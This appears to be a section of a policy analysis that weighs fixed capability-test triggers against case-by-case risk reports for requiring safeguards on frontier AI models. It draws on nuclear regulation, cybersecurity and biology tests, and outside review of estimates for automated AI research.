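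### Fixed triggers or case-by-case risk reports

A fixed trigger, such as the one in the sample entry, requires a particular safeguard when a test gives a particular result. A risk report like Anthropic's relies instead on an argument from all the evidence.

Fixed triggers work best when the person applying them would gain from a lenient answer, because the developer chooses the threshold before it knows which product will cross it and how much a delay would cost. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance prevents motivated reasoning about it later. A trigger is also easier to audit. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that checklists are clear, require less technical skill from government inspectors and suit well-understood hazards. They found very mixed evidence on whether checklists are harder to game, since a company that knows what the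 inspector will look for can prepare for it.

The case for reports is that AI dangers are often new and poorly understood. A report can cover a danger that nobody listed in advance, just as a Canadian laboratory has to assess an engineered pathogen that is on no list. It can also account for safeguards and for who will use the model, which a capability test leaves out. A fixed rule might keep requiring a safeguard that has turned out to be useless. Fixed triggers also give a company an incentive to deny that a model has crossed one, as Karnofsky described.

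Reports have a matching weakness, because they let the company argue its own case. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour making risk assessment a strong part of AI rules, but they warn that it is very difficult when uncertainty is high. They suggest that governments might have to slow or pause development until the methods improve. That would be a large sacrifice to make for lack of good measurements, though relying on bad ones might be worse.

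British nuclear regulation combines fixed limits with judgement. Koessler and colleagues report that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is "unacceptable" and that one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The wide range between them is left to judgement, but no argument can justify a plant above the upper limit. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to use those numbers, but a developer could copy the structure. A trigger would set the minimum safeguards, and a report could add to them but never remove any.

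How much a trigger should require depends on how good its test is. In cybersecurity, a successful attack is hard to deny, so crossing the threshold can reasonably bring burdensome restrictions. In biology, the tests are weaker, so doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold should be enough to require filters and better security, as it was for Claude Opus 4. Outside reviewers should examine any claim that a model needs less protection.

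A numerical trigger is least useful for automated AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to the company's threshold but too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed it. A report with compulsory outside review suits that risk better, and the review should begin well before the estimate reaches the threshold.
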